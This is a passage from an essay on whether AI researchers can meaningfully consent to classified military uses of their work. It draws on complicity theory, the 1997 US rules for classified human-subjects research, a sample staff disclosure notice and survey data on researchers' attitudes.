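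Consent also fails to authorise wrongs. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, explains that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, and most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime.

Defenders of this view want AI researchers to think about complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The leading account is *On complicity and compromise* (2017), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. They define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could help to cause, another person's wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. Someone who pardons a wrong that is already over has contributed nothing to it. An AI researcher falls between these two cases if her work helped the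 government do something wrong.

*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in Ethics & International Affairs of the book in which they developed their account of complicity, says the degree of complicity depends on how essential and central the contribution was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether anyone could reverse it. A researcher's general improvement to a model is remote from any one air strike, and the strike would probably have gone ahead without it, but she can't take it back. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists their factors for personal responsibility, which are whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the act was wrong. She can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

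These factors imply that informed consent can make a researcher more complicit. Suppose two colleagues wrote the same training code. One read a full account of its military uses and agreed to them, while the other never heard of any. The first gave much better consent, and for that reason she is more complicit if the uses are wrong. A patient's informed consent relieves the surgeon of blame for cutting her, but the researcher's consent increases her own blame without reducing anyone else's.

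Most of this extra blame comes from what the researcher who signs knows, since a colleague who learned the same facts and stayed, but signed nothing, would be nearly as complicit. Signing might also add some blame of its own. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, argues that a person can be liable for someone else's wrong if she authorised him to act on her behalf, even if she didn't help cause it. But an officer isn't acting on the researcher's behalf or pursuing a goal she set, so her signature probably adds little blame beyond what comes from her knowledge.

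### Taking part without making a difference

A researcher might answer that her contribution was too small to matter. Bazargan-Forward tests this excuse with a villain who openly raises money to hire an assassin. Hundreds of criminals send small sums, and the total is far more than he needs, so no single donation makes a difference to the murder. Still, it is hard to believe that none of the donors is responsible for it.

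In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2010) discusses a similar case, the Allied airmen who started the firestorm in Dresden in 1945. Hardly any of them individually affected how many people died, but he holds each accountable because each intentionally took part. Accountability need not mean punishment. On Levine's reading, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a minor participant's obligations include regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with the country he bombed.

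*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes two of Kutz's other examples that are closer to AI research. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as consumer products. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he has doubts about its aims. In the second, a pacifist named Miriam works in a university laboratory, where the US defence department funds her research on technology that will probably be used in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes no sense apart from the larger project it serves, so she can't sincerely separate the two.

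Pauer-Studer objects that many people can separate them easily because they are good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job as harmless is coherent given the aims and rules of her institution, however comfortable Miriam feels.

By that standard, most AI researchers have a better answer than Miriam. Someone who improves a chatbot with millions of ordinary users can explain her whole job without mentioning the armed forces. She is more like the engineer than like Miriam, because he also makes one component for many products. But his case depends on his having reason to believe that the modules go into mines. An AI researcher had no comparable reason in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 she had read about the contracts in the news.

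### Whether ignorance excuses

If knowledge increases complicity, ignorance ought to reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, a fitness centre employee who presses what he thinks is a light switch. The switch starts a treadmill, which throws Mary to the ground and breaks her arm. Under the usual rule, John's mistake excuses him unless he is to blame for it, as he might be if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier failure a "benighting act" because it leaves a person ignorant when she later does something wrong.

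The rule is a problem for agreed non-disclosure, on which the first view relies. A researcher who knowingly agrees not to be told about secret uses has helped to cause her own ignorance. Her agreement might therefore be a benighting act, in which case her ignorance would not excuse her. Some philosophers add that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he realised at the time that he was doing wrong. This condition protects a researcher who signed a vague contract without thinking about it. It gives less protection to one whose offer letter said plainly that governments might use her work in ways she would object to and that she would never find out, even though her employer's candour makes her consent better.

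An engineer usually has no way to learn the secret, whether she signs or not. Alexander Sarch, a legal scholar at the University of Surrey, argues that deliberately staying ignorant is only sometimes as bad as knowing, and he bases his account on a duty to investigate reasonably. That duty could not require an engineer to break secrecy law, but it might require her to read the published contract terms and ask her manager about them. If she avoids doing so because she would rather not know, her ignorance excuses her less. If she asks and gets no answer, she has done what she reasonably can.

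A researcher who has read about a contract that may allow targeting can also foresee harm to somebody, though she will never learn who. The encyclopedia describes a dispute over how specific a person's expectations must be before she is to blame for a result. On the stricter view, John must have foreseen that Mary in particular might break an arm, while on the looser view it is enough that he foresaw that someone might get hurt. The looser view is more plausible here, since the stricter one would excuse a person who handed bombs to strangers without knowing their plans.

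Much of the blame for staff ignorance may belong to the company. In *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, Hormio imagines Sharon, who sells toasters in good faith, unaware that they have loose wires. Her employer had switched to a cheaper factory and never told her about the fault. Large organisations have to divide up information, so an ordinary employee often can't see what she is part of. Hormio thinks organisations have fewer excuses, because they can pay people to find out. If an AI company signed a contract without the right to monitor its model, its executives should answer for the resulting ignorance before its engineers do.

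The argument from complicity is right that a researcher can't consent on behalf of the people her work may harm, but that doesn't make her consent irrelevant. Suppose a man asks a friend to drive him to the bank and doesn't mention that he plans to rob it. The friend's consent couldn't have made the robbery permissible, but the man still wronged him by making him part of it without his knowledge. An employer that involves its staff in work they might consider gravely wrong owes them the same honesty. If knowing participation makes a researcher more responsible, she has even more reason to want the facts before deciding whether to take part.

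Lepora and Goodin don't think complicity is always wrong. Their book discusses Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. They say a complicit person "has a case to answer", and sometimes she has a good answer. An AI researcher might say that her work helps defend a democracy, or that she can restrain her company better from inside. Secrecy makes either answer hard to check, because she can't judge whether the good outweighs the harm without knowing roughly what the model does for the armed forces.

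### A veto for every contributor

Another argument against requiring consent is that it would give each of the many people who build a model a veto over its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that in medicine, consent gives one non-expert a veto over some interventions, even against the wishes of many other people. This is reasonable for a patient because it is her body, and her refusal rarely prevents anyone else from having the operation. Contributors to a model share one system, so a single refusal would block a use for all of them. If 500 people contributed and each independently had a one per cent chance of objecting to some use, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. A pacifist could block a missile defence system that every colleague supported. The veto would also cover civilian uses, so another contributor could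 keep the model out of hospitals.

O'Neill makes a similar point about public health. City officials have to choose one standard of water purity for all households, so they can't wait for everyone's consent. Citizens influence the choice through politics instead. People who think consent is the wrong test would treat military AI the same way. Staff could vote through a union or elect members to a review board, and legislatures could decide which uses to forbid. The majority would sometimes overrule a researcher, as it overrules citizens on other matters.

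The argument defeats a requirement that every contributor consent to every use, but not a requirement that each person consent to her own participation. When someone declines to join a drug trial, the trial goes ahead with other people. Similarly, a researcher who moves to another project after learning of a contract doesn't stop her colleagues from fulfilling it. Even after losing a vote on a collective decision, she still has to decide whether to keep working.

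Secrecy weakens collective control too. Staff who vote on a contract without knowing what the model will do are no better informed than an individual who signs a form, and Congress had learned little about the 2026 agreements by July. A legislature can at least hold closed hearings and demand classified records, which an employee can't do. But the foreigners whom a strike might kill have no vote in either body, so public control in the United States protects them only to the extent that Americans care about people abroad.

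### Military research funding as enlistment

Individual choice may also come too late to matter much. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that the US defence department and academic AI researchers have long shaped each other's plans, a process they call "mutual enlistment". By the time a scientist decides whether to apply for a grant, officials have described the problem they want solved, often in terms borrowed from her own field.

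Their evidence is a collection of calls for research proposals. They began with 46,175 entries from a US government database, kept the 9,292 from the defence department, and then kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents dated from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the text, sort it by topic and find programmes that the department repeated from year to year, and then read selected calls closely.

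The calls repeatedly connect basic research to weapons, though scientists often regard the two as morally separate because basic research has no particular product in view. A 2024 fellowship funded "blue sky" work without specific applications, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An army call to historically Black colleges sought research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and suggested using it to help aim artillery. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department. In a debate there about the ethics of such money, an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher was classed as "non-weapons" research because the university hadn't built any weapons onto it.

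Scientists influenced the department too. In some funding calls from 2017 and 2018, it dismissed deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, for its "crippling fragility", and in several it forbade applicants to use the method. From about 2020, the department increasingly treated AI as inevitable in its calls, even while listing its defects. Widder and colleagues found the same pattern across many subjects. The department would praise a popular method, name one remaining problem, and offer money to solve it under battlefield conditions.

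They conclude that the label "basic research" lets scientists avoid moral questions about how the military may apply their work. If so, more disclosure might not help. The calls were public, so anyone who applied for the lidar money could read about the artillery. The label "general-purpose" may have the same effect at an AI company, where an engineer can tell herself that she is improving a tool for everyone and never think about the soldiers who use it.

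The evidence supports the claim about funding calls better than the claim about scientists. A call shows what officials hoped to buy, though Widder and colleagues say their examples are indicative, not a survey of the whole collection. They didn't ask applicants what they believed about their work. A professor who answers a defence department call knows who is paying her, but the researcher hired to improve a chatbot in 2023 did not. The paper gives a good reason to look beyond individual choices, but it doesn't show that better-informed individuals would choose the same way.

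### Asking too much of consent

Manson and O'Neill worry that institutions already rely on consent for things it can't do. In a passage reproduced in Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent*, they hope to see "the juggernaut of informed consent requirements" reformed and reduced. O'Neill's earlier paper explains part of the problem. Any description of an action leaves out some detail, so completely specific consent is an illusion. Longer forms aren't necessarily better, because they may protect a hospital against lawsuits while overwhelming the patient.

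An AI company could misuse consent in the same way. It might give each new employee a forty-page form listing every government use its lawyers could imagine, with a box to tick beside each one. If an engineer objected to a strike, her manager could point to the box she had ticked. The form would shift responsibility from the executives who chose the customer to an engineer who had no part in that choice, without making the people targeted any safer.

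O'Neill doesn't want to abandon consent, though. She recommends giving people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and the power to change their minds, so that they can judge whether anyone is deceiving or coercing them. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her criticism of how medical ethicists think about autonomy but finds this solution inadequate. Classified AI work fails even her modest test, because researchers without a security clearance can't find out how a model was used, while a patient who wants more detail can ask for it. O'Neill's criticism therefore counts against long consent forms, but it also supports the complaint that secrecy leaves researchers unable to check what their employers tell them.

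### What the researcher is answerable for

On this view, the hypothetical researcher didn't consent to the classified uses in 2023 and didn't need to. The company owned her method and could sell a model that contained it. She did nothing wrong by developing the method, because she couldn't have foreseen the contract and wasn't to blame for her ignorance. If an officer later used the model to do something wrong, her work may have helped him, but she has a complete excuse for what she did before the news broke.

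Once the researcher reads the news, she has to justify continuing to improve the model. The case against her is fairly weak, because her contribution is remote from any particular operation and she can't know whether any operation is wrong. But she can't answer it by telling her manager that she accepts the contract, because she can't accept it on behalf of the people who might be harmed. Avoiding the news wouldn't answer it either. She would have to give a reason for staying, such as a belief that the armed forces will mostly use the model well, and keep checking whether the evidence still supports it. She could also join colleagues who are pressing for a review board, or campaign for a law against the uses she fears.

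Her employer is also at fault if it let her learn about the contract from a newspaper when it could have told her. That would be unfair to her, even though the employer didn't need her permission to sign.

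## What could be disclosed without revealing secrets

Secrecy law stops an employer from describing military operations, but usually not from telling staff who the customer is or what the contract forbids. The four views differ on whether such facts could ever be enough for informed consent. In the 1990s, the US government faced a similar question about volunteers in secret experiments and decided that a study could be classified and still require their informed consent.

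### The radiation experiments and the 1997 memorandum

During the Cold War, the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Energy Department, carried out radiation experiments on people who didn't know they were taking part (Steven Aftergood, *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy*, 2016). In January 1994, President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to find out what had happened and propose ways to prevent a repeat. The committee reported in October 1995.

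The committee found that the government could still conduct secret research on people if it followed the Common Rule. The committee accepted that some of this research served national security but thought that such studies should be a "rare event". It worried that the rules allowed exceptions to consent and required no special review of secret projects.

*Building Public Trust*, the administration's reply from the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group, lists what the committee wanted for every classified study. Researchers would obtain consent from all participants, tell them which agency was responsible and that the project was classified, and keep permanent records. A panel of experts and citizens from outside the government, all with security clearances, would have to approve the study.

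Clinton adopted most of this in a memorandum of 27 March 1997, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). These are its main rules:

1. Nobody may waive informed consent. Review boards can waive it for some low-risk studies, but not for secret ones.
2. Researchers must tell volunteers that the project is classified and explain what that means.
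3. They must also name the federal agency that sponsors the study. The agency may stay anonymous only if its head decides that naming it could compromise intelligence sources or methods, and that the study poses no more than minimal risk to the volunteers.
4. The review board must include a person from outside the government who holds the necessary clearance.
5. A board member who thinks a study should not go ahead can appeal against its approval to the head of the agency. If that fails, the member can appeal to the director of the White House science office, who may decide alone or convene a new board of cleared outsiders.
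6. The board must decide whether volunteers need classified information to give valid consent.
7. Every year, each agency must report how many secret studies it has under way, how many it has finished, and how many people took part. The science office must publish the totals.

The head of the agency must also personally approve each study.

The fourth rule falls well short of what the committee asked for, because it replaces a panel of outsiders with one seat on an ordinary board. The working group didn't explain the change, but it rejected a similar panel for secret releases of radiation into the environment because a new body would add bureaucracy and not necessarily protect the public any better. The other board members can outvote a single outsider every time, so her influence comes mainly from her right of appeal.

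Under the sixth rule, withholding a secret from volunteers can make their consent invalid, and someone who knows the secret must check whether it does. This is a partial concession to the view that nobody can consent to uses kept secret from them. The memorandum doesn't specify what happens if the board decides that volunteers need the information. Presumably the agency would have to give them clearances or abandon the study.

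### What became of the rules

In a statement the next day, *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, Clinton (1997) recalled his promise that the committee's report would not be "left on the shelf to gather dust". The agencies had a year to write his changes into the Common Rule through a joint regulation, but they appear never to have done so. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Develop Notice 443.1*, the department's lawyers concluded in June 2015 that the memorandum was still in effect. The department described the memorandum's requirements as additional to the federal regulations, which would make little sense if the regulations already contained them. The last major revision of the Common Rule didn't add them either.

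If there was no joint regulation, the government has probably been violating another part of the memorandum for decades. Clinton barred agencies from conducting classified research on people after the first year unless they had issued final rules containing his changes. Taken literally, the ban began in March 1998. The Energy Department nevertheless set up a central review board for classified studies in 2012, according to ORISE's *Human Subjects Research*. Nobody could have sued to enforce the ban, because the memorandum states that it creates no enforceable rights. A 1997 U.S. Senate bill would have denied federal support to classified research that no board had reviewed, but it never became law.

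The U.S. Department of Energy eventually put the rules into its own directives. Its *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016) banned all waivers of consent and required the board's outside member to be neither a federal employee nor one of the department's site contractors. It also included a form on which each board lists the unclassified title, number of participants, risk level and next review date of each of its secret studies. According to Aftergood, the department did almost all of its classified research on people for other federal agencies, which paid the full cost.

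An order of November 2019 replaced that notice (White, *DOE O 443.1C, Protection of Human Research Subjects*, 2019). The order's current version, dated November 2024, is weaker on one important point, because boards may now waive consent for some categories of minimal-risk research (U.S. Department of Energy, *Protection of Human Research Subjects*, 2019). In other ways it is stricter than the memorandum. The consent form must identify which part of the study is classified, and researchers must tell participants how to get a copy of the form they signed, even if the form is secret.

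Continued publication of the counts is less certain. The order has the department send its yearly summary to the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence, or both, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. Outsiders who want more than totals have to request it. In March 2019 the U.S. Department of Energy began searching its files for its latest list of classified studies because John Greenewald, who collects government records, had requested it under freedom-of-information law.

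The Defense Department also adopted much of the memorandum. The University of Nevada, Reno's *60. Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research* lists review by a full board with at least one voting member who isn't a federal employee, a statement that the study is classified, and a right of appeal to the defence secretary. The department revised its instruction again in July 2025. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* shows that classified studies now also need review by the part of the department responsible for them, and that consent forms must disclose the department's funding. Both sources are university guides to the instruction, so they are weaker evidence than its text that every older protection survived the latest revision.

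This history is some evidence that secrecy and disclosure can coexist. Two departments with many secrets have told volunteers that a study is classified and who is paying for it, and neither has dropped the practice as unworkable. There is much less evidence that the rules protect anyone, because outsiders can't see how often a board refuses a study or one of its members appeals.

### Applying the rules to an AI company

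A company could adapt each of the seven rules for its research staff.

| Rule for secret studies | Equivalent for AI researchers | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No waiver of consent | The company asks everyone whose future work will go into a model for classified use | Thousands of people contribute, many of them in small ways |
| Statement that the study is classified | A notice that governments use the model in secret, with an explanation of what staff will never learn | Hardly any for the 2026 agreements, which the government announced |
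| Sponsor's identity | The name of each agency that uses the model | An intelligence agency may refuse to be named |
| Cleared outside member | A reviewer from neither the company nor the government | The government decides who gets a clearance and what they may see |
| Appeals | A route from the reviewer to the company's board, an inspector general and Congress | The company can end a contract but can't overrule an agency |
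| Finding on whether volunteers need secret facts | A finding for each type of use on whether researchers could decide without secret facts | Researchers object to different things |
| Annual public counts | The number of projects that use the model, by type of use | A sudden rise could reveal military plans, and the company may not know the numbers |

Most of these obstacles are smaller than they look. For example, a company could publish counts in broad ranges, several months late, so that nobody could use them to predict an operation. It is harder to arrange for a cleared reviewer, someone with a security clearance who examines secret uses on behalf of people who may not see them. A president can order agencies to admit one, as Clinton did, but a company can only ask for one in its contract, and in 2026 the Defense Department broke with Anthropic over much smaller demands.

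The reviewer would also have a much larger job than a member of a research board. A board reads the plan for one experiment before it begins, but a department with thousands of users may send a model far more requests than one person could read. The reviewer would have to approve types of use in advance and then check a sample of requests. The Energy Department's form is a useful template for this. An agency could list each project that uses the model under an unclassified title, such as "translation of captured documents", with its type and the date of its next review.

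No existing research rule would require an agency to do any of this, because using a model in an operation isn't research on human subjects. The Common Rule now excludes authorised operational activities for defence and intelligence. The Defense Department's instruction also excludes operational testing of weapons and equipment.

A company could also copy existing protections against pressure from supervisors, without asking the government for anything. The Advisory Committee found that in the armed forces it is often hard to tell a request for volunteers from an order. The Defense Department now forbids supervisors to influence their subordinates' decisions about joining a study, or to be in the room when researchers ask the subordinates for consent. If researchers recruit Defense Department personnel in groups for a study with more than minimal risk, the board must appoint an independent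 ombudsperson to watch. The 2016 Energy Department notice classed the department's own employees and contractors as vulnerable subjects.

An engineer may find it hard to say no when the manager who decides her bonus asks whether she is happy to work on a model for the Pentagon. If the company wants an honest answer, someone outside her chain of command should explain the contract and record what she says. This would help make her consent voluntary, which better disclosure can't do.

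### A one-page notice for research staff

Most of what a company could disclose would fit on one page. The notice below is from a fictional company with one classified customer and doesn't mention any operation.

> *To all research staff: classified use of our models.* The US Department of War runs our general-purpose model on a classified network and plans to use it for supply planning, translation, intelligence analysis and recommending targets. If you work on training or testing, your work probably goes into this model. Our contract lets the department use the model for any lawful purpose, with two binding exceptions: it may not use the model to attack anyone unless a person has examined and approved that attack, or to search bulk data about Americans. The exact wording is on the staff website. The law allows other uses that you might refuse to help with if you knew about them. We control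 the filters that make the model refuse some requests. The department can ask us to change them, and each January we will tell you how many changes we made at its request. We can see how many requests the department sends, but we can't read them or check for ourselves whether it keeps to the limits. A few of our engineers hold security clearances, and so does one reviewer who works for neither us nor the government. She reads a sample of requests every three months, and each January she will tell you whether she saw everything she asked to see and whether she found a use outside the limits. If the law prevents her from answering, we will tell you that she gave no answer. We will give you 30 days' notice before we add a classified customer, relax a limit or give up control of the filters. If the law forbids advance notice, we will tell you on the first day we can. You will not learn about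 particular operations, now or later. You can take questions to the staff ombudsperson, who will not tell your manager what you say.

The government, the companies and a federal court have already made public nearly every kind of fact on the page, but each chose what to reveal, so a researcher may not find every kind for her own employer. The April letter from Google staff asked for the contracts themselves. Those would be better for anyone willing to read them, but a page in ordinary language would help more people understand the terms.

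If reports of Google's contract are accurate, the company could not honestly tell its researchers that both of the contract's limits are binding. Its page would have to explain that "should not" is weak wording and admit that Google has no veto. Managers may not want to send that page, but researchers would learn more from it than from a list of principles.

Thousands of people would receive the notice, so a company should also expect it to leak and include only what the customer has agreed to make public. Some agencies would refuse to be named, and then the company could at least tell staff that it has a customer it can't identify. Staff would still lack an important fact, but they would know it was being withheld.

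### Harm to volunteers and harm to others

The 1997 rules mainly protect volunteers from harm to themselves, which makes them an awkward model for AI companies. Suppose the army is testing an antidote to a secret nerve agent. A volunteer needs to know that the antidote may damage her liver, but she may not need to know which country makes the nerve agent. The secret is separate from the risk to her, so a board could reasonably find that she can give valid consent without knowing the secret.

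An AI researcher's main concern is what her work helps other people do, not risks to her own health, and the secrecy covers those uses. A reviewer who applied the sixth rule honestly would often have to conclude that she needs classified information to give informed consent.

The exception for anonymous sponsors would also work badly for AI research. It lets an agency hide its name if the study poses almost no risk to the volunteer. Writing training code poses almost no risk to the engineer, so an intelligence agency worried about its sources could nearly always stay anonymous. An AI version of the rule would have to be based on the risk to the people the model might be used against.

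In a separate recommendation, the committee asked review boards to make sure that volunteers fully understand the sponsors and purposes of the research. The sponsor's identity doesn't change the risk of injury, so the best explanation for disclosing it is that some people would refuse to help one agency but gladly help another. An AI researcher has the same interest in choosing whom she helps. The 1997 rules therefore give a fairly good reason to tell her who the customer is, though they don't show that she can consent once she knows.

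### What a cleared reviewer can report

A reviewer may see an analyst use the model for something that half the research staff would find appalling, but she can tell the staff only her conclusion, not what she saw.

A conclusion can be useful even when the reasons for it are withheld, as the ethics committee's assurance is in the placebo studies. A reviewer with a security clearance could give AI researchers a similar assurance, much as the cleared members of the review body would in Turner's framework.

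But her verdict can't be more informative than the limits she checks. If the contract allows the model to recommend targets, she can truthfully report that every use was within the limits, and a pacifist still won't know whether the model was used to recommend targets.

Even her verdict might be secret, because reporting that an agency had broken the ban on searching Americans' data would reveal that it had run such a search. Before she started, the company and the agency would need to agree on the answers she could give, including what she could say if she found a violation. Otherwise the agency could classify only the unfavorable findings.

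The reviewer would also depend on the agency for access, because it could withdraw her clearance or decide that she had no need to know about an awkward project. She would therefore report in the notice whether she saw everything she asked for, which would let her warn staff that she had lost access without describing anything secret.

A reviewer of secret AI work who found a serious violation would need to report it to someone with a clearance and the power to act. Under the 1997 memorandum, every appeal stays within the executive branch. The Energy Department's current order also allows the final appeal to go to the Director of National Intelligence, whose agencies may have commissioned the study. The reviewer would do better with a right to approach the congressional intelligence committees, which don't answer to the president.

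### How far the notice would satisfy each view

Defenders of the first view would accept the notice and might think it is more than the company owes. The notice would strengthen their case considerably for new staff, because someone who reads it, has another job offer, and still joins has knowingly agreed not to be told about particular operations. It wouldn't strengthen their case for work that people finished before they read it.

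The invented company's page names the types of use, sets two firm limits, and provides for notice of changes and an outside reviewer. Among those who favour broad consent, Sheehan would probably be satisfied with this, while Hansson and his colleagues would also want the reviewer to be able to refuse a new type of use. An equally candid page about Google's reported terms would satisfy neither, since it would disclose that firm limits and independent oversight were missing.

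Defenders of the third view would consider the page enough for only some researchers. A researcher who objects only to domestic surveillance could rely on the ban as long as the reviewer keeps confirming it, because the remaining secrets wouldn't change her decision. A colleague who accepts targeting only if officers check each recommendation carefully would still lack what she needs. The page includes a promise that a person will approve every attack, but she can't learn from it how long that person spends on each one.

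People who think consent is the wrong test would still want the company to send the notice, because the company owes its staff honesty, but they would not want it treated as a consent form. An engineer who has read in the notice that the model recommends targets also loses the excuse that she had no reason to suspect it.

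## Whether knowing the purpose changes people's answers

The fictional notice lists several types of use. A shorter notice could have said only that the department may use the model for any lawful purpose. If people would accept the shorter notice but refuse some of the listed uses, the shorter notice omits information material to their decision. If their answers would be the same either way, the list adds nothing, and Hansson is right that a general description can give a person all the information she needs.

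Surveys can test this by asking a general question and then a specific one. Few have done so with AI researchers, and the best evidence comes from people deciding whether to donate tissue.

### Surveys of AI researchers and engineers

In September and October 2019, 524 researchers who had published at either of two leading AI conferences answered a survey, the results of which were published in 2021. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. A single question about "military AI" would not have shown this difference. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly.

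The question about resigning assumes that a researcher would find out about such a use. That was reasonable in 2019, when a company would have needed a team to build a weapon. With a general-purpose model on a secret network, a researcher who had promised to resign over autonomous weapons might never learn that the model was being used for them.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked about defence work more directly. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies between March and May 2020 and received 160 replies. Their general question was whether people felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project that the defence department funded. Thirty-eight per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral,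 and fewer than a quarter negative.

The survey also included an experiment in which each person read one of five descriptions of a defence contract that their employer might bid for, and said how willing they would be to work on it. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather to help US disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing. Among those who read about augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in combat, only 42 per cent were. The headset contract was much like the HoloLens contract that Microsoft employees had protested against a year earlier.

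Only 21 people read about the weather project and 19 about the headsets. With 19 people, a result of 42 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 20 to 65 per cent. Still, the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant, and each person read only one description, so comparing them can't have influenced the answers. The headset description didn't mention killing, so the result probably understates how much a plainly lethal use would have put people off.

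The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did ask about lethal uses. It surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to Executive Gov (2022), and at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with such uses. CSET's later comparison of the two surveys reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, and many also worried about AI recommending lethal force to a person who then decides. Respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with AI that audits payments, helps after natural disasters or plans battlefield supplies. All of these uses, except perhaps disaster relief, are military, so an engineer who knows only that her work has a military use has little basis for deciding whether she would object.

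Only about one per cent of the engineers RAND contacted responded, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. CSET also points out that being comfortable with a use is different from being willing to work on it. An engineer may think that armies need targeting software and still not want to write it.

Telling people how their work will be used can increase their willingness to do it as well as reduce it. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 45 per cent of people who felt negative about defence work in general said an administrative or non-combat purpose would make them more willing. Statements of principle seem to have less effect. Over half of the 72 people who answered a question about the defence department's new ethical principles for AI said the principles made no difference to them.

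### Letters and polls from 2025 and 2026

These surveys are old, and opinion may have changed since. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a global online survey from 2015 in which 67 per cent wanted an international ban on all lethal autonomous weapons. It also cites a 2024 survey in Japan that found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found little research beyond case studies on whether ethical concerns keep AI companies away from defence work. Nobody appears to have asked a sample of AI researchers about a list of military uses since the "any lawful use" policy of January 2026.

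The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", signed by Google and OpenAI staff during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, gives some idea of what AI company employees would say. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* quotes its two objections, to domestic mass surveillance and to "autonomously killing people without human oversight". NewsGhana's *Tech Workers Rebel as Pentagon Blacklists Anthropic Over AI Guardrails* (2026) counts 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The letter shows that hundreds of people at these companies care enough about particular uses to object to them publicly, but it can't show how many of their colleagues agreed, because the signatories chose themselves.

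In March 2026, Morning Consult (2026) polled 2,200 American adults about the same two uses in a survey commissioned by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Asked whether the US military should have safeguards against both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, 66 per cent said yes and 18 per cent said no. But people who objected to only one of the two uses could not say so, and a consent form with one tick box for both would have the same fault.

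People who work in defence also distinguish between uses, and can support military AI in general while ruling out a particular one. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96 per cent agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent that AI should not autonomously control the systems that command them.

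People's answers may depend on the foreign threat as well as the use. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. AI professionals may differ in how much this matters to them. In the CSET survey, 40 per cent of those who already felt positive about defence work said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing, compared with 9 per cent of those who felt negative. For some researchers, then, a consent form that lists "target selection" but not whom it would be used against still omits something material.

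### Tissue donors before and after

*The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports on a June 2014 survey that asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about a fictional biobank. In total, 1,599 people took part, about 60 per cent of those invited. The survey first asked whether they would donate tissue and medical information for "any research study that it allows, without further consent from me". It then described seven kinds of research that might trouble some donors and asked, for each one, whether respondents would still give the same general consent if the biobank might use their samples for it.

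| What the biobank might do with the samples | Willing to donate |
| --- | --- |
| General question, no purpose named | 68% |
| Make stem cells carrying the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Grow human kidneys or other organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Study the origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Look for genes that make people more violent | 58.1% |
| Create vaccines against biological weapons, which might require the government to develop such weapons | 56.5% |
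| Develop patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Develop safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

The largest fall was under 19 percentage points, but different people objected to different uses. Of the 1,083 people who said yes to the general question, 762, or 70 per cent, refused in at least one of the seven cases once they knew how the work would be used.

Hansson could reply that the survey itself prompted the objections. Before the seven cases, it warned that some research might conflict with donors' religious, cultural or philosophical beliefs, which could lead people to look for objections. But willingness didn't fall for the stem cell case, which came with the same warning, and this suggests that the warning wasn't the whole explanation. People seem to have reacted to the specific purposes, not just to being told a purpose.

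The same result partly supports Hansson, though he is wrong about abortion and weapons research. Telling people about the stem cells, or even the pigs, barely changed the total, so a biobank loses little by describing such research in general terms.

People answering the survey's general question, labelled "blanket consent", were told that a committee would review each study to make sure it protected their privacy and would help society. The question therefore tested something closer to broad consent, but without the specific limits that usually come with it. The committee's approval did not satisfy people with moral objections, presumably because they didn't expect the committee to share those objections. An AI company that relies on a review body can expect its approval to leave some staff unsatisfied too.

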